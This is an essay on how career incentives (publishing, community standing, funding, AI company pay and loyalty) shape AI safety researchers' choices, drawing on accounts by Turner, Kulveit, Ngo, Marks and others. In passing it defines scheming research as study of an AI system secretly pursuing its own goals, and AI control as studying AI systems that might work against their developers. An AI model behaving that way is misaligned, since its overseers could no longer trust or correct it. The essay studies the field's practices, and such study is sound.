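This objection does little to weaken the first stage of Critch's advice, because a student can know that she is writing a paper to learn, whatever effects the paper turns out to have. It matters more at the second stage, because if nearly any improvement in machine learning can pass as safety research, a student can say she has moved to safety without changing her work. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* repeats Critch's warning against early rationalising and treats publication as a trade, in which researchers work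 on what their community values so that it will listen to them later. "Publishing good papers is not the problem, deluding yourself is," its author writes. The MIT student made such a trade and did not yet know whether it had worked.

### The case for doing a PhD

Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that the field undervalues the degree. Gleave founded FAR AI and finished his PhD at Berkeley in 2022. He is mainly concerned with training "research leads", people who can come up with research ideas and judge which are worth pursuing. An independent researcher may need six months to find out that an idea doesn't work, while a student with a good mentor can get an opinion on a new idea every week.

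He also thinks a PhD offers unusual freedom. A student with a hands-off adviser can work on almost any topic, and three to five years of funding is long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas. At companies and non-profits, someone more senior has often already set the research agenda. He accepts many of the standard criticisms of PhDs, including that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact and that many students waste their freedom on safe, incremental work. He says a PhD does not, by default, teach people to evaluate a theory of impact.

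He had taken a similar position years earlier, as a fourth-year student replying to the MIT essay. He said the complaint about academic incentives didn't match his experience. He had worked in quantitative finance, industrial AI labs and academic research, and had found serious problems with incentives in all three. He advised deciding what to work on and then finding a place whose incentives happen to suit it, even for the wrong reasons. But he granted that people overestimate their academic freedom, which can lead them to absorb the incentives without noticing.

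This is probably the closest any safety academic in these accounts comes to saying that career pressure didn't affect his choice of topics, though his claim is weaker than that. It is also compatible with the MIT student's story. Two students in the same department could truthfully give different accounts, since one whose favourite problem publishes well feels little pressure, while one who wants to build something no journal would accept feels a lot.

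The two essays also prompted disagreement about how much useful work academics can do before they have tenure, a permanent post. The MIT student believed they can do almost nothing directly useful until then. Another participant guessed that about 80% of junior computer science professors at top universities get tenure, so a typical one could safely spend some time on unpopular topics, though not on something that nobody else in the department cared about. The student thought this was plausible for computer science but not for bioengineering, though neither of them had good data.

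A critic commenting on Gleave's essay said it had missed the most important objection, which was that many PhD programmes teach bad methods, sometimes reward fraud, and train students to write to sound clever rather than to explain things clearly. The critic argued that anyone who could not find an honest and capable adviser would learn more about research in almost any other job. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them, but he disagreed that almost any other job would teach them more. He said that even a mediocre programme teaches people to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment with different random starting points, and report how uncertain the results are. He often found these practices missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

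Another commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* thought, contrary to Critch's advice, that people motivated by the risk of human extinction should generally not do a PhD unless it contributes directly to alignment. Someone else pointed to Stephen Casper, who did safety research during his PhD. A PhD spent this way takes much less time away from safety work. A student who takes the stricter view gives up the chance to train by doing publishable research, but also has less need to rationalise their research choices.

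### Researchers who do without journals

Outside universities, the pressure can discourage academic publishing. Ford's article describes safety researchers who post their findings on preprint servers, where papers appear before peer review, or on LessWrong. Hobbhahn, now chief executive of the non-profit Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing.

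Those reasons are about urgency, and a researcher could hold them even if doing so hurt their career. Krueger had earlier collected the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in machine-learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. These answers are mostly about habit and convenience. Skipping peer review can also be a response to career incentives set by a different audience. Gleave told Transformer that researchers have less incentive to publish at major conferences if their standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

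Some readers thought this account was out of date. One replied to Transformer that most scholars in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the exceptions do work that academics don't find interesting. If that is right, many newcomers to the field now have their work judged by academic reviewers as well as by the safety community.

### Distortion or quality check

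Everyone in this dispute agrees that peer review in machine learning works badly. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed it to chatbots that ICML, one of the largest conferences, published a long statement condemning the practice. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* compares the process to a random number generator. One of Transformer's readers claimed that academics plant small "sacrificial" flaws in their papers so that reviewers will ask for harmless changes and leave the substance alone.

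Skipping peer review has drawbacks too. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream venues. A competent reviewer would catch the duplication. In another paper that Ford quotes, critics compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. They think that a close-knit group of worried researchers is liable to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An outside reviewer who doesn't share the worry is well placed to object.

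Whether a reviewer's influence counts as distortion depends on what it changes. A reviewer who insists on a baseline makes the answer more reliable without changing the question. The social-impact researcher with the unnecessary methods had to add work that improved nothing in order to publish. The greatest loss comes when a student expects rejection and never asks the question, because no reviewer will know it happened. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask researchers what they would cut if they no longer faced reviewers. A good experimenter would keep the baseline, while the author who added trivial theorems would presumably cut them.

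Reviewers look for novelty and sound methods, so they are also poorly placed to judge whether a question bears on the risks that safety researchers care about. Gleave thought that funders connected with effective altruism were much better at picking important problems, but that most of them were worse than academics at telling whether someone had carried out the research well. When he helped one such fund assess grants, he spent at most a tenth as much time on each applicant as an academic adviser would, and usually saw only the final write-up. If a project failed, he found it very hard to tell whether the idea had been wrong or the researcher had carried it out badly.

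## Accounts from the safety community: standing, approval and funding

Safety researchers also face pressure from their own community. Many post their work on LessWrong, where readers vote on it and criticise it publicly, and many rely on a small number of funders who share the community's concerns. Even a student with a tolerant adviser may work to please this audience. Alex Turner, who finished his doctorate in Oregon in 2022, gives the most detailed account of doing so in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), which lists his mistakes.

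### Turner's account of his PhD

Turner started his PhD in 2016 and worked for a time on computational chemistry. He then badly wanted a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, and decided that he would rather be expelled than miss it. That decision gave him the courage to find a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety, "funding be damned". He was choosing his topic against career pressure, since he was willing to risk his funding for it, though he doesn't say whether the move had any bad consequences.

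Once he was working on alignment, he felt insecure about his credentials and decided to begin by earning respect. This was sensible, because other people's feedback was at first a better guide than his own taste. But earning respect became a goal in itself. He worried about upvotes, about winning arguments, and about leaving any gap in a post that a commenter could attack. If something by a high-status person confused him, he assumed that he had misread it.

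It is harder to tell how much this pressure changed his research. His main example is a decision he made after noticing the habit. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, brought him a new approach to alignment that began with questions about people, such as why neuroscientists don't stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He expected to end up looking a little silly, but thought that even a 5% chance justified risking some of his reputation to get more people to look at the idea. He says his earlier self would have waited until he understood every part of it, an attitude he calls "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism". If his guess about his earlier self is right, fear of criticism would have delayed an idea he thought promising.

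Standing also affected what Turner studied. He admired several researchers who knew a lot of physics and mathematics, and felt he owed a debt until he could match them. He worked through subjects such as analysis and topology partly for this reason, and partly because a list of prerequisites gave him a clear way to improve. One commenter felt partly responsible. This person had studied a good deal of science largely because it was exciting, so some of the knowledge that intimidated newcomers like Turner had apparently been acquired for enjoyment. The commenter guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour.

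### Comfortable problems and a change of mind

Turner also regrets staying with familiar problems, and wishes he had stopped working on two of them much earlier. One was impact measures, which score how much an AI system's actions change the world so that its developers can penalise large side effects. His version, attainable utility preservation, discourages a system from changing its ability to pursue another goal, even a randomly chosen one. The other was his theorems about power-seeking, which show that for many possible goals the best strategy tends to involve gaining or keeping power.

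In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable with the idea because he didn't know where the different problems would fit. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. Looking back, he calls this "a rationalization, plain and simple". He stuck to work with well-defined boundaries because it felt good to prove new theorems.

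Comfort is not a career motive, and Turner lists this mistake under "non-social mistakes", but his comfortable work also helped his career. By the end of his PhD, NeurIPS had honoured two of his papers as spotlights. He is proud of the papers, but notes that spotlights might not save the world. He never says that he kept proving theorems in order to publish, though he might have stopped sooner if conferences had rejected them. Neither he nor anyone else can easily tell how much longer the rewards kept him working on them.

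His loss of faith in older approaches is a different case because it was a change of view. After Pope's ideas made him more hopeful about alignment as a whole, he became more pessimistic about several existing proposals, including his own impact measure, which he now considers "pointless for AGI alignment". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He was troubled that his new understanding did not seem to give him any specific objections to them. He suspected that he had doubted them for some time but had been unwilling to admit it until he had another reason for hope.

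Turner later revised this explanation in a comment. He still thought he had been deluding himself, but he now believed there had also been an intellectual reason. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into choosing the right objective for an AI system and getting the system to adopt it. As Turner understood the problem better, he came to think that much of this reasoning, which the older proposals relied on, was inappropriate. This second account makes his change of mind look considerably more reasonable than the first did.

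### Whether regret is evidence of distortion

One reader of *Looking back on my alignment PhD* thought Turner was too hard on himself, since most of his social "mistakes" looked like ordinary stages of learning. The reader argued that a beginner who finds a paper confusing has probably misunderstood it, while an experienced researcher is more likely to have found an error, so it makes sense to defer at first and less later. Trying to catch up with productive people also seemed to the reader a decent way to learn what one needs to know. The reader saw the episode with Pope as a success, because Turner had built up credibility by being careful and then used it to support an idea that deserved attention. The reader also worried that newcomers would take the essay as advice to do the opposite of what Turner did, right from the start.

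A colleague who had also moved on from impact measures agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, but thought that understanding power-seeking was, and asked why Turner wished he had stopped sooner. Turner replied that he found it implausible that someone in the future would say alignment might never have been solved without his work on power-seeking. The colleague found it plausible because other researchers might build on his theorems to design systems without dangerous incentives. The colleague had also often sent the power-seeking paper to researchers at DeepMind, who took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than the older informal argument. Turner conceded that imagining such a retrospective can make good research look trivial, but he thought it was fair in this case.

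Neither critic denied that Turner had cared about respect or enjoyed proving theorems, but they disagreed with him about whether the resulting choices were bad. A researcher who says "I should have stopped earlier" is judging the value of the work as well as making a claim about motive. Turner could be right that he proved theorems for comfort and wrong that the field would have gained more from something else. Someone else might pick a topic purely for approval and have no reason to regret it because the topic turned out to be important.

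Turner dates most of these realisations to the spring of 2022, when he had just become excited about Pope's theory. People who have just found what looks like a better idea tend to think they wasted time on the old one, and if the new theory disappoints, the years he spent on power-seeking may look better. So his regret is weak evidence that career pressure did any damage. His descriptions of particular moments, such as worrying about upvotes or glossing over a confusing comment by an important person, are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how the research turned out.

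Pope described a similar experience in his own comment. He said his thinking improved substantially when he understood that high-status alignment researchers could be wrong in large and, to him, obvious ways. Before that, when a senior person seemed to be making a simple mistake, pressure to conform had pushed him either to assume the person was right or to invent a more complicated mistake for them so as not to insult them. Pope thinks this pressure limits which ideas people have in private as well as which ones they express. Turner later went further, suggesting with "medium confidence" that the community's ideal of taking ideas seriously had often meant changing one's life to serve the goals of its powerful members.

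### Research that earned no credit

People can also resist career pressure and be worse off for it. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, described such a case in a 2026 comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*. At the group's first retreat, in early 2023, the members spent a lot of time discussing what held language models back, including the lack of a scratchpad, similar to the pen and paper people use while thinking. They also thought it obvious that software built around a model, now called a harness, would help. Kulveit thinks they broadly understood why models were bad at acting on their own and how to fix it.

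These ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and kept working on the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." He thinks that if ACS had pursued the other ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money.

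Another commenter, who offered to make a small donation, estimated from public records that ACS had received around $2 million. Kulveit then explained that the difficulties had mostly been in 2023–25, and that since 2026 the group's funding had increased and it was growing reasonably fast. Lack of credit may not have been the main cause of even those earlier difficulties. ACS was doing theoretical work, which the alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey liked least, and funders might have hesitated to support it even if the group had published its other ideas. But the account is good evidence that some researchers knowingly gave up an opportunity.

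Ngo replied that communities that reward people for steps not taken will do better in the long run. Others in the discussion tried to work out how to do this. One suggestion was for researchers to publish a hash of each dangerous idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone confirm later that the text existed. Someone who had considered doing this said that proving you had a good version of an idea would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, too much work for an idea you don't intend to pursue. Another participant thought that coming up with an idea is a small part of what makes a capabilities advance difficult. The would-be donor pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something, and proposed instead taking credit away from people who do harm.

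Holding back may also achieve nothing. One researcher recalled pushing hard for EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. The researcher was later unsure whether this had made any difference and might not push for it again. A funder who wanted to reward ACS for its silence would have to judge how long the ideas would have stayed unknown without ACS publishing them, and ideas that seem obvious to one group have probably occurred to others.

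### Who gets attention

Kulveit also argued that the community notices the wrong people. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left, and then warned publicly about the company and AI risk. Kulveit agreed that Kokotajlo had acted with integrity, but said that much of the attention came from his having been at OpenAI, and that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had refused to join would have struggled to get noticed. This gives young researchers an awkward incentive to join such a company, because refusing to join earns less recognition than leaving later.

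Others in the discussion of *What just happened?* disagreed about how common this is. One said that early employees of AI companies get far more respect than people who stayed away, citing the theorist Scott Garrabrant as someone whom podcast hosts and conference organizers overlook. To check, this commenter had searched YouTube for both men and found many talks and interviews for Ngo but only a couple of presentations for Garrabrant.

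Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, reported the opposite. He said that in his circle, having worked at an AI company seriously damages someone's reputation, especially if the work was on capabilities, and that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event than to invite a former AI company employee. Someone else in that circle deliberately keeps a social distance from anyone who has joined an AI company. Others suggested that Garrabrant gets fewer invitations because his work is so technical, or that some people dislike giving talks. One researcher had turned down many invitations for that reason.

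Both descriptions could be accurate, since a third commenter contrasted the circle around LessWrong with a broader professional community in which company employees look like experts and have plenty of money. A researcher may face opposite pressures depending on whose approval they want. Avoiding company work doesn't always lower a researcher's standing, because Habryka's circle approves of that choice. People in that circle who avoid company work may find it hard to know how much the approval influenced them.

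### Whether incentives change what people believe

John Wentworth thought Kulveit's account was true but lacked the appropriate mood. He said he could very likely earn ten times his current income in a capabilities job, but would rather have trouble getting funding than take a few million dollars for work that would probably make him and everyone he loves die sooner. He thought people who start considering such a job without this danger in mind are probably looking for an excuse to do something prestigious and profitable.

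Kulveit answered that most people can't keep this up in a healthy way. He argued that hardly anyone decides to help bring about a disaster for a lot of money, but that people's beliefs shift until the well-paid or prestigious option seems harmless, or even helpful. He calls this an "epistemic distortion field". People will consciously justify their choices, but he thinks the deeper effect is on beliefs they never put into words. In his view, intelligent people aren't protected, because they come up with better justifications.

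Kulveit based this on a view of the mind in which motives such as status, power and sex compete with abstract ideas, and people do not keep their desires cleanly separate from their beliefs. He thinks he knows tens of people who hold on to their view of the danger even when it is to their disadvantage. But those who do so by letting fear of catastrophe overrule everything else may be harmed by it. He compared them to people who avoid sex because they fear hell, and thought this state of mind was bad for conceptual research. He would rather see the incentives change than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves.

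Wentworth agreed that this describes most people but said his own method was different. He notices a pull towards mainstream status, prestige and power, and whenever it acts on him, something in his head screams "IT'S A TRAP!" He distrusts the pull because he thinks it promises status and power but mostly rewards conformity, a reason unrelated to AI. He would like to teach this reaction to others but suspects people have to learn it the hard way.

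Another commenter objected to Kulveit's account, arguing that not everyone rationalises, since at least one participant had just put avoiding catastrophe ahead of money, and that it is healthier not to. But Kulveit held that everyone rationalises somewhat, which is a weaker claim than the one the commenter was attacking. Wentworth's example counts against the stronger claim, because if he could really earn ten times as much, money is not deciding what he works on. It provides less evidence about approval, because the pull he has learned to distrust comes from the mainstream, and people around LessWrong can offer rewards too.

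A more troubled account came from a commenter who had quit a job to help lead the German branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The commenter had almost no money, which didn't feel like a sacrifice, but admitted they might eventually stop if the money didn't come. While writing the comment, they noticed thoughts about impressing Ngo and Kulveit, and then immediately found themselves justifying posting it. The work is campaigning rather than research, but the account fits Kulveit's milder claim well, because the commenter recognized the pull of status and still felt it.

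Kulveit gave no examples of particular researchers whose beliefs had shifted, so his claim remains an experienced insider's generalisation.

### Grants, jobs and titles

Much of the safety community's funding comes from people connected with effective altruism, particularly longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority. In 2023 someone who ran career support for effective altruists wrote that people with only a handful of funders to apply to may defer to the funders' preferences and pursue less valuable projects as a result. The adviser had heard a few first- and second-hand accounts from organisers of local groups who felt that funders were pushing them to recruit more people into longtermism. The adviser warned that these were impressions and might not reflect what the funders intended.

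The adviser was sympathetic to longtermism but worried about people taking it up under pressure, whether or not it suited them. Newcomers also tended to overlook good training outside the community, such as established biosecurity degrees, in favour of community-branded courses. A commenter added that longtermist careers have strong incentives of their own, including the higher salaries at companies that build AI, and disclosed having chosen to work on biological risks over AI. These accounts support the idea that money and approval influence which cause people work on, but they are weaker evidence of how someone already in alignment chooses between, for example, interpretability and theory.

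Job seekers describe a more immediate problem. One person looking for AI safety work outside the United States was not sure of ever finding any. Another wrote that people entering alignment are often torn between learning what will get them a job and learning the background they need for alignment, which they have to do in their spare time. They added that no university offers a major in alignment, and that the closest degrees and jobs may make the alignment problem worse by advancing capabilities. In this account, career pressure affects what people learn, and so indirectly what they can research.

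In the discussion of *What just happened?*, someone who said they cared deeply about AI safety described needing a grant and an official title before they could do anything significant. They felt a strong pull towards having enough money to live on and a title "that I can explain to new people I meet and my mom". Here the grant made the work possible, and the writer doesn't say that it changed the topic. None of the other researchers and job seekers here report dropping one topic for another to fit a funder's call for proposals. People may well do this, but applicants who look at what funders want before choosing a project may never have another topic to drop.

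The nearest thing to such an account is a comment about how grantees spend their time. Another participant in that discussion described the junior researchers who followed Redwood Research into AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Redwood chose control because of its own position and the state of the field, and many juniors copied the work without understanding those reasons. The commenter thought many of them more or less wasted their time. Small grants and short training programmes made this worse, because participants felt they had to start running experiments by the third day. They might have done better to spend six weeks reading and writing down their thoughts, then two more drafting experiments that AI companies could run internally.

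The commenter wondered whether these researchers were afraid to tell a mentor or grantmaker that they wanted six weeks to work out why anyone was studying control. The commenter guessed that mentors and funders would respond better than juniors expect, and thought it was up to the senior people to make this clear.

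## Accounts from AI companies: money, prestige and loyalty

AI companies often pay safety researchers far more than universities or grants do. They also have the largest models, and people who work there may hope to influence how AI develops. In his 2026 essay *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo describes how these attractions affected him. He joined DeepMind in 2018, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. He has since left OpenAI.

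He devotes a small part of the essay to his own motives and makes many more claims about why his former colleagues did what they did. Some of them have explained their own choices, and several researchers from AI companies replied to him in the comments.

### What Ngo says about himself

Money, prestige and closeness to power helped draw Ngo to OpenAI, and once there he found it hard to doubt the people in charge. In 2022 or 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued to him in person that faster progress on algorithms would make AGI safer. The argument was about a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers don't yet know how to use well. If someone finds much better algorithms after the stock has grown very large, AI could improve abruptly and leave people little time to react. According to this argument, finding the algorithms early would avoid the jump.

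Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the stock of computing power. He was shocked, because he had been unable to seriously consider that Altman might not mean what he said. He now believes Altman was lying about his motives, although Altman could also have changed his mind or failed to see the conflict. Ngo is more reliable on his own reaction than on Altman's motives, and he describes that reaction as "flinching away from the possibility" of no longer trusting Altman. He partly blames Altman's manner, which he found unusually earnest.

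While writing the essay, Ngo also reread an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few discussions before ChatGPT of the field's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and found that he had given it a strong downvote. He thinks he was scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI, and says he is horrified by how sycophantic he used to be. The vote is on record, but he had to reconstruct his reason for it years later.

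Only one of his admissions is about a research project. In 2019, on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, he worked with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic on training virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. He was very unproductive, and now puts this down to feeling alienated from the work. He doesn't say that he took the project on for his career, or what he would rather have done.

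In his clearest decision about a research topic, he went against career pressure, giving up money and prestige when he left DeepMind for Cambridge to do conceptual research. In a comment on his essay, he said he deserved more credit for this than for leaving OpenAI, a departure triggered mainly by the break-up of Miles Brundage's team. He could have stayed at OpenAI, but with much less freedom in his research.

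Ngo gives strong evidence about why he chose an employer and how loyalty limited what he was willing to think about that employer, but little about whether he picked research problems for the sake of his career.

One reader suggested that Ngo was still following incentives, because his contrarian essays had earned him a good deal of status and approval. Ngo had conceded something similar elsewhere in the discussion, saying that readers should be more sceptical of him and his advice because he was recommending that people give up money and prestige after gaining both at OpenAI. His admissions probably harm him less now than they would have in 2021. They are still more believable than a flattering story would be, because he could have made his case about the field without mentioning the downvote.

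### Why he thinks his colleagues were rationalising

Ngo explains how emotion warped his own and his colleagues' reasoning by placing people on a spectrum from fully sincere to fully scheming. Sycophants fall in the middle. They avoid criticising or contradicting powerful people, or even feeling cynical about them, and can be mistaken about why they believe what they say.

DeepMind had long favoured reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some safety researchers justified building large language models as a safer path to AGI than this. But alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic first made language models larger and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to them. Ngo thinks that people who were really scared of reinforcement learning would not have pioneered this, and he calls it significant evidence that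 the safety argument was insincere.

The inference works only if the people who made the argument also did the work, and Ngo doesn't recall who first made the argument. Someone might also fear a system that learns everything by trial and error, but accept a little reinforcement learning on top of a model that has learned from human writing. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, still believes language models were the safer path.

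The commenters had several other explanations, of which only the desire for money is a form of career pressure. One thought it laughable to deny that AI researchers are at least partly motivated by money and the chance to work on cool projects. They remembered Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, staying up late to write code when he was new to machine learning and saying that he could be really good at it. Another commenter thought that most people in AI safety are more excited by AI than repelled by it, so they are pleased by a more capable model before they worry about it. A third thought the disagreement could be explained without discussing motives, because people who start from very different assumptions about AI will disagree about strategy even if they reason honestly.

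WebGPT is a useful case because a second person who was there also described it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told Ngo that the project would help safety because browsing would make models more honest. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied in the comments that they had argued with everyone involved at the time, and had considered this "obviously not a good theory of impact". This researcher did not work on WebGPT or ChatGPT, but studied what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what people want.

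That reply supports Ngo's claim that the safety case for WebGPT was weak, and shows that the people working on it had heard objections, though they may have rejected them in good faith. The researcher agreed with much of Ngo's history but did not recognise their own reasoning in it. They had resisted a project that colleagues found attractive and chosen another, which they no longer believe helped with alignment either, though they are confident that it didn't advance capabilities.

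Ngo retracted one of his claims about motives. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power and encouraged others to build bigger ones. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had based the claim on Amodei's role as team leader and senior author of the paper. He still suspected that the source was too charitable.

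That mistake shows how easily someone can infer the wrong motive from an outcome, even when he later worked at the same company. Ngo acknowledges that motives are hard to infer in general. One commenter told him there were two ways to show that people had been rationalising. He could prove that a clear-eyed person would have seen that the downsides of their work outweighed the benefits, or show that their arguments were too bad or inconsistent to be honest attempts to work out the answer. Ngo said he didn't feel able to do the first, because he would need to know how AI would have developed without their work. He relies on the second. He thinks their arguments were skewed and that people failed to revise them after ChatGPT.

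### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Ngo examines Paul Christiano's reasoning more closely than any other alignment researcher's. Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and originally presented it as a step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. He later wrote a retrospective on RLHF.

In the passages that Ngo quotes, Christiano defends the work by its effects. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations. He also argues that without RLHF people would "implicitly underestimate the capabilities of AI systems for longer", and that the resulting overhang would make progress slower now but more abrupt later. Similarly, he would prefer that training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion,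 because investors would then have less room to increase spending suddenly.

Ngo finds these arguments very suspect. He points to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. As he reads them, people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a supervised version with 175 billion. That would make RLHF extremely valuable to a company selling a chatbot. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, told him the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same kind of people who then judged it.

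At first Ngo said that the correction didn't change his point much. When a reader asked why, he accepted that it might bring the hundredfold difference "a long way down". He still objected that Christiano had published a striking result about RLHF shortly before ChatGPT came out, then left it out of his analysis of RLHF's effects. Ngo argued that if Christiano thought the result was misleading, he should have said so.

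The omission is a fair reason to doubt that the retrospective is neutral. It is weaker evidence of why Christiano took up RLHF years earlier, because people often defend a heavily criticized decision too strongly, even when they made it for good reasons.

Other evidence complicates the charge of rationalisation. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a severe critic of AI companies, had welcomed an early OpenAI paper on using human feedback to train models to write summaries. Yudkowsky confirmed that he was happy the researchers had expected the method to break down when pushed too hard and had measured how much it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful, and it moved him slightly towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

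People with little to gain also found the overhang argument persuasive. One commenter had once found it extremely convincing, but now thinks recent events count against it. He encourages others to work at AI companies, but said he was not using such arguments to gain power himself. Another commenter still defended the argument and said Ngo had misunderstood it. On this commenter's reading, early work on capabilities brings powerful AI sooner but slows progress at each level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. Since disinterested people could believe the argument, company researchers may also have believed it for ordinary reasons, even though it suited their employers.

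### Leaving for theory and government

Christiano's later career fits poorly with the idea that prestige decided what he worked on. *What just happened?* gives him some credit, but not much, for leaving AI companies to work in government, because Ngo sees this as exchanging one kind of power for another. A reader pointed out that Christiano first left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that works on theory, and moved into government later. He is now cutting back on his government work to spend more time on theory. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, also left for the same organisation.

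The reader thought these moves should surprise anyone who believes alignment researchers worked on RLHF and WebGPT because they wanted to do something that felt important. Ngo answered that people mainly want to work somewhere prestigious and well paid, and then tend to do what their colleagues approve of. He added that after a few years at an AI company they gain less and less by staying, so it is not very surprising that some leave.

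This may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test. If staying at a company suggests that a researcher is drawn by prestige, and leaving suggests that they already have enough of it, no researcher's career can count against the explanation. It would be more informative to know what Christiano and Hilton turned down when they left, and whether they had wanted to work on theory while still at OpenAI.

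Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI he worked on debate between AI systems and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". At DeepMind he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. By Irving's account, the immediate reason for building stronger models was that weak ones couldn't do what the experiments needed, and a researcher with no interest in money might have reached the same conclusion.

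When Irving explained his move to the Institute, he wrote that technical safety work at AI companies improves safety but also speeds up AI progress. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo considers this the closest Irving has come to a retrospective.

Irving says there that he still felt uncomfortable even though he accepted the arguments. He doesn't concede that his reasons were rationalisations, or mention prestige or pay. Ngo might say the discomfort was a sign that Irving partly knew better. It could equally be the normal feeling of someone who has taken a risk on other people's behalf and doesn't know how it will turn out.

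### Staying at Anthropic

Marks, who runs Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply from someone still at a company. He said he was probably a central example of the people Ngo wanted to persuade to do something else, and he took seriously the possibility that he should. Reading Ngo's descriptions of Christiano's decisions, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. He agreed that he should change his own approach if those decisions had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had, because Ngo had said little about the benefits of alignment research.

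He also gave a scientific reason for starting with RLHF. Researchers have to compare a complicated method such as debate with a simpler one to find out whether the complicated one works. Otherwise they can't tell whether the debate itself helped or the system just benefited from human ratings. This reason would apply equally in a university.

Marks proposed checking one of his own motives by asking himself how he would feel about publishing his work. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, he probably isn't doing it to help Anthropic beat its competitors. He admitted that he had recently been publishing less, which he called "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work was too mundane to write up, and some involved details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some would also make models more commercially valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue against colleagues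 who cared more about winning the commercial race or feared helping competitors.

This is one of the few descriptions by a current employee of how a company's interests affect safety research, in this case by influencing what gets published. Marks doesn't say that he avoids topics because he couldn't publish the results. His test covers loyalty to Anthropic but not personal ambition, since a researcher who wanted fame would be happy to publish. He accepted that he might be rationalising the value of his work in other ways.

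Ngo thought the difficulty of publishing came from the type of work. Marks had compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and replied that such engineers would also find it hard to publish.

Marks thought that people who want to improve the world should very rarely work on accelerating the AI company they prefer. He recommended independent research groups, government institutes and companies' own safety teams, though he thought some company safety researchers should consider moving to the outside organisations, depending on the person. He advised people choosing a job to talk to thoughtful people outside AI companies, because company staff may exaggerate the good that a new recruit could do. He explained why he thinks his own work is useful but didn't discuss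 his pay or standing, so his reply doesn't show what he would do if other jobs offered the same rewards.

### Irpan's move to safety

Safety work at DeepMind was not always an obvious way to get ahead. When Ngo arrived in 2018, few people there took AGI seriously, so the technical AGI safety team struggled to recruit and mainly hired people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds. Someone who worked on communications and policy at the company from that year recalled in the comments that middle managers pushed back when staff wanted to discuss the risk of extinction. After months of internal lobbying, the safety team could publish more about AI safety without internal disapproval, as long as the tone was positive. The situation improved as the subject became more respectable. Joining the team may therefore have meant resisting career pressure early on and following it later.

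Alex Irpan made the move in 2024, after eight years on Google's robotics work. His essay about the decision begins with reasons he calls boring. He had been on the robotics team longer than his manager or the two managers before that, and he wanted a change. He was also curious whether he could succeed in a new field, and had enough of a safety net if he failed.

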